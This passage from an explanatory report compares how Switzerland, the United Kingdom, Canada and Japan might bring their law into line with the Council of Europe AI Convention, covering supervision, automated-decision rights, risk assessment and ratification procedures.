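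The other area is supervision. The data-protection commissioner, the financial regulator FINMA and OFCOM each oversee only part of the field, and some Swiss regulators are not independent enough for the Convention. Parliament could widen the mandate of one or more existing authorities or create a new one. In OFCOM's minimum version, existing regulators could investigate but not issue binding decisions or penalties. That may not satisfy Article 26 unless a court or another authority can act on what they find.

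The treaty only requires a state to consider whether it needs to ban any uses of AI. The Swiss constitution already prohibits public bodies from restricting fundamental rights without a legal basis. The office therefore thinks a statutory ban on AI uses by public bodies would be largely symbolic, since parliament could later repeal it. The University of Oslo researchers, by contrast, wanted such bans for the Norwegian police. That part of the Swiss constitution does not bind companies, so only an explicit rule could ban them from using AI in a particular way.

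### An illustration: the welfare office and the lender

In this invented example, a cantonal welfare office uses AI to score applications for support, and a private bank uses it to score loan applications. In each case an employee looks at the score and rejects the application. The Convention applies in full to the welfare office. For the bank, the table is based on the assumption that Switzerland applies the Convention's provisions to companies, as the justice office expects.

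| Convention duty | Cantonal welfare office | Private bank |
|---|---|---|
| Information for contesting the decision (Article 14) | Partly met: the constitution guarantees a hearing and reasons. A new rule should cover the score | Not met: data-protection rights cover only fully automated decisions. New rule needed |
| Equality (Article 10) | Met in principle: the constitution bans discrimination, though it may be hard to prove | Partly met: no general ban. The treaty does not clearly require one |
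| Risk assessment (Article 16) | New rule needed, probably in cantonal law | Partly met if the data processing is high-risk. New rule needed for other rights |
| Supervision (Article 26) | Wider mandate needed: cantonal data-protection authorities cover only personal data | Wider mandate needed: the commissioner and FINMA each cover part |

The rejected welfare applicant is better protected than the rejected borrower. The welfare office must give reasons whether or not it used AI, so a new rule would only have to ensure that those reasons explain the score's role. The bank has no comparable general duty. At present, the borrower can also have fewer rights when an employee uses the score to decide than when the system decides alone. If the decision were fully automated, the borrower would have the rights to be told about it, to respond and to ask about the system's logic.

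An amendment to the Data Protection Act could correct this by extending Articles 21 and 25 to partly automated decisions. But it would not help the welfare applicant, because cantonal law generally governs how cantonal bodies handle data. The canton would have to change its own law. A federal AI law would not in itself close the gap either, because it would face the same division of powers. Ratification would commit Switzerland as a whole, though the Convention's clause for federal states may give it some leeway.

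Risk assessment and supervision are harder to fit into existing statutes. Both must cover AI systems that use no personal data, so the Data Protection Act is not an obvious place for them. Parliament could add the same requirements to many sector laws, but a short common act would be simpler. This is the best argument in the Swiss findings for a new statute, though it does not support a comprehensive one.

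### A draft act, but perhaps not an AI act

The government originally wanted a draft ready for public consultation by the end of 2026. OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 28 October, gives spring 2027 as the new date for the consultation. The same day, the Federal Council took note of an interim progress report.

So far the non-binding work has produced more. OFCOM has published a report on AI measures in sectors such as transport, energy, health and the media, based on a survey of all federal agencies. It has also published a guide to help companies and associations write voluntary codes, with model text at three levels of detail. According to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), participants from business, academia, politics and civil society at a February meeting broadly welcomed the combination of legislation and voluntary measures. Codes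 can start sooner than legislation, which usually takes several years, but the justice office's analysis concludes that codes cannot replace legislation.

OFCOM describes the coming text as a "draft act for consultation", with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The text need not be a Swiss AI Act, though this description suggests one. An earlier version of OFCOM's page *Artificial Intelligence* called it a "consultation draft", and the law firm Homburger's *Swiss AI Regulation* calls it a proposal to incorporate the Convention into Swiss law.

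A single bill can amend many statutes. After parliament passes it, the new rules on automated decisions would be in the Data Protection Act, those on official procedure in the procedure acts, and so on. A lawyer advising a bank would still look in the laws that already govern banks and personal data. A comprehensive AI law would instead remain a separate statute.

The government could also pass a short act for the common rules and amend existing laws for the rest. The February 2025 decision favours amendments but allows for this. The Bundesamt für Justiz thinks Swiss law should define an AI system if Switzerland ratifies, because duties such as risk assessment apply specifically to AI. A law with a definition, an assessment duty and a supervisor would be recognisable as an AI statute, but it would be far smaller than the AI Act and would not need that act's risk classes or product approvals.

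After the consultation, the Federal Council must send its proposal to parliament, and citizens can then demand a referendum on ratification. Switzerland is therefore unlikely to ratify soon after the consultation opens.

### Pressure for less and for more

Economiesuisse, the umbrella organisation for Swiss business, rejected AI-specific legislation on the EU model. Other business representatives told OFCOM in 2024 that they feared bureaucracy and preferred selective changes to existing laws. Many wanted to see how EU countries applied the AI Act before Switzerland acted, and some opposed a "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss rules that differ from or go beyond the EU's. However, businesses did not all agree, and few companies answered OFCOM's questionnaire.

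The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules, which strengthens the case for waiting. But this is mainly an argument against copying the AI Act, which the Federal Council has already ruled out, and it doesn't show that existing law satisfies the Convention. The objection to a Swiss finish may even conflict with the treaty, because the AI Act's right to an explanation is narrower than the Convention's duty to provide information. Switzerland might therefore have to go further than the Act on that point.

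Civil-society groups want more protection, especially from discrimination. In 2024, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch published an appeal in which a broad coalition called on the Federal Council to act against discriminatory AI. Others want a general equality law that would also bind companies. The Bundesamt für Justiz accepts that stronger anti-discrimination law would help where AI is involved, but treats it as a political choice. That is a fair legal reading, because if the standard is the protection people would have without AI, a country with weak rules for private lenders can meet it with equally weak rules for AI lending. The Convention's separate duty to take measures against inequality gives campaigners a better argument, but it leaves the choice of measures to the state.

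Two members of parliament made different requests in 2023. Marcel Dobler asked the government to clarify the legal position of AI and promote innovation, and Barbara Gysi filed a motion calling for stronger participation rights for employees whose employers use AI. OFCOM agrees that labour law may need some specific changes, for instance where AI evaluates staff or influences hiring. But it argues that the same problems of transparency and discrimination arise outside the workplace, and that the government should address them in the general legal framework. This position is hard to reconcile with a preference for rules that are as sector-specific as possible.

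## Relying on existing law or a light statute: the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan

The United Kingdom signed the Convention on the day it opened for signature, and Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025. None of them had ratified it by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, and none has a law like the AI Act. The UK mostly relies on laws that predate modern AI. Canada tried to pass an AI statute but failed, and Japan's statute imposes almost no enforceable duties.

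### The United Kingdom's case for existing law

*Countries signed the first-ever international AI treaty* reports that the Lord Chancellor, Shabana Mahmood, described the treaty as a way to use AI "without eroding our oldest values" when she signed it for the UK. The Ministry of Justice later told Parliament what would follow ratification, and a speaker in a March 2025 Lords debate quoted its statement and asked what the plan was (Parallel Parliament, *European Convention on Human Rights*, 2025).

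The question came up again in the Lords on 23 June 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence: Global Governance* (2026). A peer quoted the government's statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification, and asked for a date. The minister gave no date and named no law the government would change. She replied that the Convention is flexible, creates no new human rights obligations and lets states choose how to implement it, including through sector-led regulation. Her reply is a fair reading of Article 1(2), but it does not show that British law is already sufficient.

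The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had given a fuller answer in February to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. In the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan sees "no significant obstacles" to putting the treaty into effect, because it mainly requires countries to make AI comply with their existing human-rights rules. But Narayan also called the necessary work "pretty extensive" and said it was "still an open question" whether the UK would extend the treaty's duties to the whole private sector.

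Narayan's starting point was that the same legal responsibilities apply whether an organisation uses AI or an older statistical method. The main laws are these:

- The Human Rights Act 1998 binds public authorities and private bodies that perform public functions. People can take them to court for breaching rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.
- The Equality Act 2010 also binds employers and businesses that serve the public. If a bank's lending model puts women at a disadvantage, the bank may have to justify it, whereas Swiss law has no general ban of this kind. Public bodies must also consider equality when they decide how to use a system.
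- Data-protection law governs the use of personal data and gives people a regulator to complain to, the Information Commissioner's Office.
- Sector laws cover fields such as finance, medicines and online safety. At least 13 regulators have responsibilities relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, but none deals only with AI.

### Where British law may fall short

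The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant decisions by automated means alone in more circumstances. Previously, they could do so only on a few grounds, such as explicit consent. Tighter limits apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records. Whenever an organisation makes a significant decision by automated means alone, it must tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

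These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) argues that merely having a "human in the loop" should not count as meaningful involvement. If the law adopted that view, the safeguards would extend to decisions where an official routinely approved a computer's recommendations. They would still not cover a decision by an official who seriously considered a risk score and then rejected a benefit claim, but the Convention's duty on remedies does cover that decision if the score "substantially informed" it.

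The claimant could still appeal to a tribunal, so the UK does offer a way to complain, but the claimant may lack information about the score. Government policy, not statute, requires central government departments to publish records of many of their algorithmic tools, and a general record doesn't show how a tool affected one person's claim.

Lord Murray of Blidworth asked the minister, Narayan, whether British redress for harm caused by AI was sufficient, "as required by the framework convention". Narayan listed claims in contract and negligence, complaints to the Information Commissioner, employment claims and reports of illegal online content. He accepted that some of these routes work much better than others. They also depend on people knowing, or at least suspecting, that an AI system harmed them.

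The UK has fewer measures for risk management. Data-protection law requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing of personal data, but this requirement has the same limits as the Swiss rule. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before its release, the minister gave only one clear example, the conditions for automated decisions. Most regulators check compliance after release. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but developers take part voluntarily and the institute has no statutory powers.

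The weakest part of the British position is that nobody appears to have tested it as a whole, as Swiss officials did with theirs. A Commons committee asked the government in 2023 to analyse the gaps in AI regulation. Asked whether that analysis had been completed, Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" of that kind. The government had examined online safety, found that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act and sought powers to include them. The minister could not say whether regulators outside the department had done similar reviews. The claim of "no significant obstacles" therefore rests on a judgement about the treaty's general character rather than an audit.

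### The committee's AI bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its conclusions on 14 September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls the law "patchy and confused" and asks for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (2026), the bill should also give full effect to the Convention.

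Much of what the committee wants goes beyond the treaty, so the UK may not need the bill to ratify it.

| The committee's proposal | What the Convention requires |
|---|---|
| Legal risk classes, with heavier duties for higher-risk systems | Measures suited to the context and to the severity and probability of harm; no classes |
| Bans on some uses, such as subliminal techniques and emotional inference | An assessment of whether bans are needed |
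| Official approval before anyone provides or uses a high-risk system | Testing before first use, where appropriate; no approval |
| Due diligence by developers and users of high-risk systems | Risk management; how far it reaches companies depends on the state's declaration |
| Notice and an explanation when a system significantly affects people | Mostly the same, though notice is "as appropriate" |
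| A single independent AI regulator with power to impose sanctions | One or more independent bodies with the necessary powers |

The committee's bill resembles the Convention's early drafts more than the text that the UK signed. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, believes that no country, which would include every EU member, has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose, so the committee is asking for more than compliance with the Convention. Its findings on transparency and remedies are more relevant to ratification, because the treaty requires both. Parliament could act on those findings by amending data-protection law and widening regulators' powers.

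In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would instead seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill to do so by September 2026. A witness told the UK Parliament committee in October 2025 that the government had described the scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". A law that narrow might reduce serious risks from advanced AI but do nothing for the benefit claimant, whose score may come from a simple model that a council bought years ago.

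Campaigners want both ratification and a broad law. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025) urged the government to ratify promptly. After the government missed its deadline of 14 November 2026 for replying to the committee, a group of organisations wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Their letter, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), includes ratification among the minimum contents of an AI bill. Passing a bill and ratifying the treaty are legally separate steps, because an act can bring British law into line with the treaty, but it is the government that ratifies.

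Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham thinks international principles should come before a British AI bill. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026, Burnham proposed that the UK use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The compact would be separate from the Convention, which the UK has already signed, and negotiating it would not settle whether British law is ready for the Convention.

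### How the UK ratifies a treaty

Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers must lay a treaty before Parliament, with an explanatory memorandum, and wait 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Parliament does not have to vote in favour. If the Commons votes against ratification, ministers must explain why they still want to ratify and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can block ratification indefinitely by repeating its vote each time. If only the Lords votes against, ministers just have to explain why they still want to ratify.

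A treaty does not change British law by itself, so the government normally puts any necessary legislation in place first. It described this sequence in October 2026 for another Council of Europe treaty, on a claims commission for Ukraine. According to UK Parliament's *International Claims Commission* (2026), ministers expect to ratify that treaty in spring 2027, "subject to domestic implementation" and parliamentary scrutiny. The earlier promise to enhance laws after ratifying the AI Convention is hard to reconcile with this practice. Improvements that go beyond the treaty's minimum can come later, but if British law falls below that minimum, the UK would be in breach as soon as the treaty bound it.

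### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada signed the convention five weeks after its proposed AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), lapsed. The government had introduced AIDA in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which was not passed before the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025.

AIDA would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, a category that the bill left for later regulations to define. Those responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased results, monitor whether their measures worked, keep records and publish a plain-language description. They would also have had to tell the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit or stopped the use of a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Companies that broke the rules would have faced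 large fines.

Much of this resembles the Convention's duty on risk management, but AIDA expressly excluded federal government institutions. Its effect would therefore have been mainly in the private sector, where the Convention's requirements are weakest. It also gave individuals no way to complain about a decision. Its supervisor, an AI and Data Commissioner, would have been an official in the minister's department, so Canada would have had difficulty arguing that the Commissioner was the independent overseer the Convention requires.

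The proposed Consumer Privacy Protection Act, another part of Bill C-27, was arguably more useful for the treaty. It would have entitled people to an explanation when a company used an automated system to make, or help make, a decision that could significantly affect them. Including systems that only assist human judgement would have closed the gap left by Swiss and British data-protection law, at least for companies. The entitlement was a privacy rule and did not depend on AIDA.

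### What Canada still has

For federal departments, the most relevant instrument is the Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using one, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review, human involvement and explanation. The department must also publish the assessment, test for bias, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

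This is closer in substance to the Convention's duties on remedies and risk management than anything in AIDA, though it is not a statute. It is a good example of the "administrative or other" measures that Article 1(2) permits. Its weakness is enforcement, because the Treasury Board, which supervises compliance, is itself part of the government. Independent bodies such as the Privacy Commissioner and the Canadian Human Rights Commission cover parts of the field under their own laws.

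The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms binds governments at every level, and federal and provincial human-rights laws prohibit discrimination by employers and service providers. Privacy law is weaker. When Canada signed, the federal private-sector privacy act let the Privacy Commissioner investigate complaints and make recommendations, but not issue binding orders. Canada has also had a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI since 2023.

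The government has since turned away from AIDA's approach. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said in June that the country should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. This makes a revival of AIDA in its old form less likely, but Canada could still ratify the Convention because it would let the country choose other appropriate measures for companies.

Global Affairs Canada's announcement, *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), names no law that Canada would need to pass and sets no date for ratification. It links the treaty to a planned AI strategy for the federal public service and says the government had sought views from Indigenous partners, experts and the public. A few months earlier, Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, had objected in *Convention on AI ensuring human rights and democracy*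 (2024) that there had been no formal consultation on whether to join the treaty or how to implement it.

### Provinces and the federal clause

The federal government can sign and ratify treaties for Canada, but it can't always carry them out. In the 1937 *Labour Conventions* case, the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, held that a treaty does not give the federal parliament power over provincial matters. Provinces control most hospitals, schools, municipal services and welfare programmes, and much of consumer and employment law.

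The Directive therefore protects people who claim federal employment insurance but not those who claim provincial social assistance. The federal Parliament could not solve this with a comprehensive AI law, because much of the missing regulation is outside its powers. Some provinces have passed their own laws. Since 2023, Quebec has required companies and public bodies to tell people about decisions based exclusively on automated processing and, on request, to give the reasons. A 2024 Ontario law allows the provincial government to set AI rules for public-sector bodies.

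Article 33 of the Convention allows a federal state to enter a reservation so that it takes on only obligations consistent with the division of powers between its central government and its provinces, cantons or states. The central government must still apply the Convention in full to itself. Where a duty falls within provincial powers and the constitution does not oblige the provinces to legislate, the federal government must inform them of the duty, give a favourable opinion of it and encourage them to act.

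This reservation would let Canada ratify before every province was ready, without answering internationally for provincial failures it could not correct. But people like the social-assistance claimant might then get no new protection from the treaty. Global Affairs Canada reports that the government consulted the provinces and territories before signing and will continue to involve them during implementation, but it does not mention the reservation. Canada can still make the reservation when it ratifies.

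Canada's Parliament has a smaller formal role than the UK's. Under a 2008 government policy, ministers present a treaty to the House of Commons with an explanatory memorandum and wait at least 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Members can debate the treaty, but a vote against it would not legally stop the government. If the treaty requires federal legislation, the policy is to pass that legislation before ratifying.

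### Japan's AI statute

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, less than four months after Japan signed the Convention. The Act covers AI in every sector, but it isn't a comprehensive AI law like the EU's, because it sets almost no binding rules for building or using AI. Its main purpose is to promote AI research and use while limiting risks.

The Act created a headquarters of cabinet ministers, led by the prime minister, to direct policy, and it requires the government to prepare a national AI plan. The Cabinet approved the first plan in December 2025. The government must also issue guidelines that reflect international norms, study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and advise those involved. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing and gives regulators no power to order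 a system off the market.

Japan sets out its detailed expectations in guidance. The economy and communications ministries published *AI Guidelines for Business* in 2024, which ask companies to assess risks, explain their systems and keep records. The headquarters adopted further guidelines under the Act in December 2025. In May 2025 the Digital Agency issued rules on how ministries buy and use generative AI, under which each ministry appoints a chief AI officer. Because these rules cover generative AI, they would not apply to an older statistical model that scores benefit claims.

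The Act gives Japan something to report on public discussion, international cooperation and, to some extent, risk. It gives much less to a person who wants to contest a decision, because it creates no right to information and no complaint procedure. That person must look elsewhere:

- The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires national authorities to give reasons when they refuse an application, though the reasons may not explain a score.
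- The Act on the Protection of Personal Information lets people request their data from companies and public bodies, but it has no special safeguards for automated decisions like those in European law.
- The constitution prohibits discrimination by the state, and separate laws cover areas such as employment and disability. Japan has no general anti-discrimination statute for private companies.

Japan's most obvious gap is oversight. The AI headquarters consists of the ministers whose departments use and promote AI, so it could hardly serve as an independent supervisor. The Personal Information Protection Commission is independent but deals only with personal data, and Japan has no national human rights institution to oversee the rest. The Diet could widen the Commission's mandate or create another body. Either would probably require a statute, though not a Japanese version of the EU's AI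 Act.

Japan appears not to have announced a ratification date or listed the legal changes it would need. Under the constitution, the Cabinet concludes treaties with the Diet's approval. Once in force, a treaty becomes part of Japanese law and ranks above ordinary statutes, unlike in the UK and Canada. But as in Switzerland, individuals probably could not rely on most of the Convention directly in court.

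Japan's declaration on the private sector will largely determine how far it can rely on its present approach. If Japan opts for other appropriate measures, its business guidelines could help address risks from companies, but they could not fill the gaps in the public sector.
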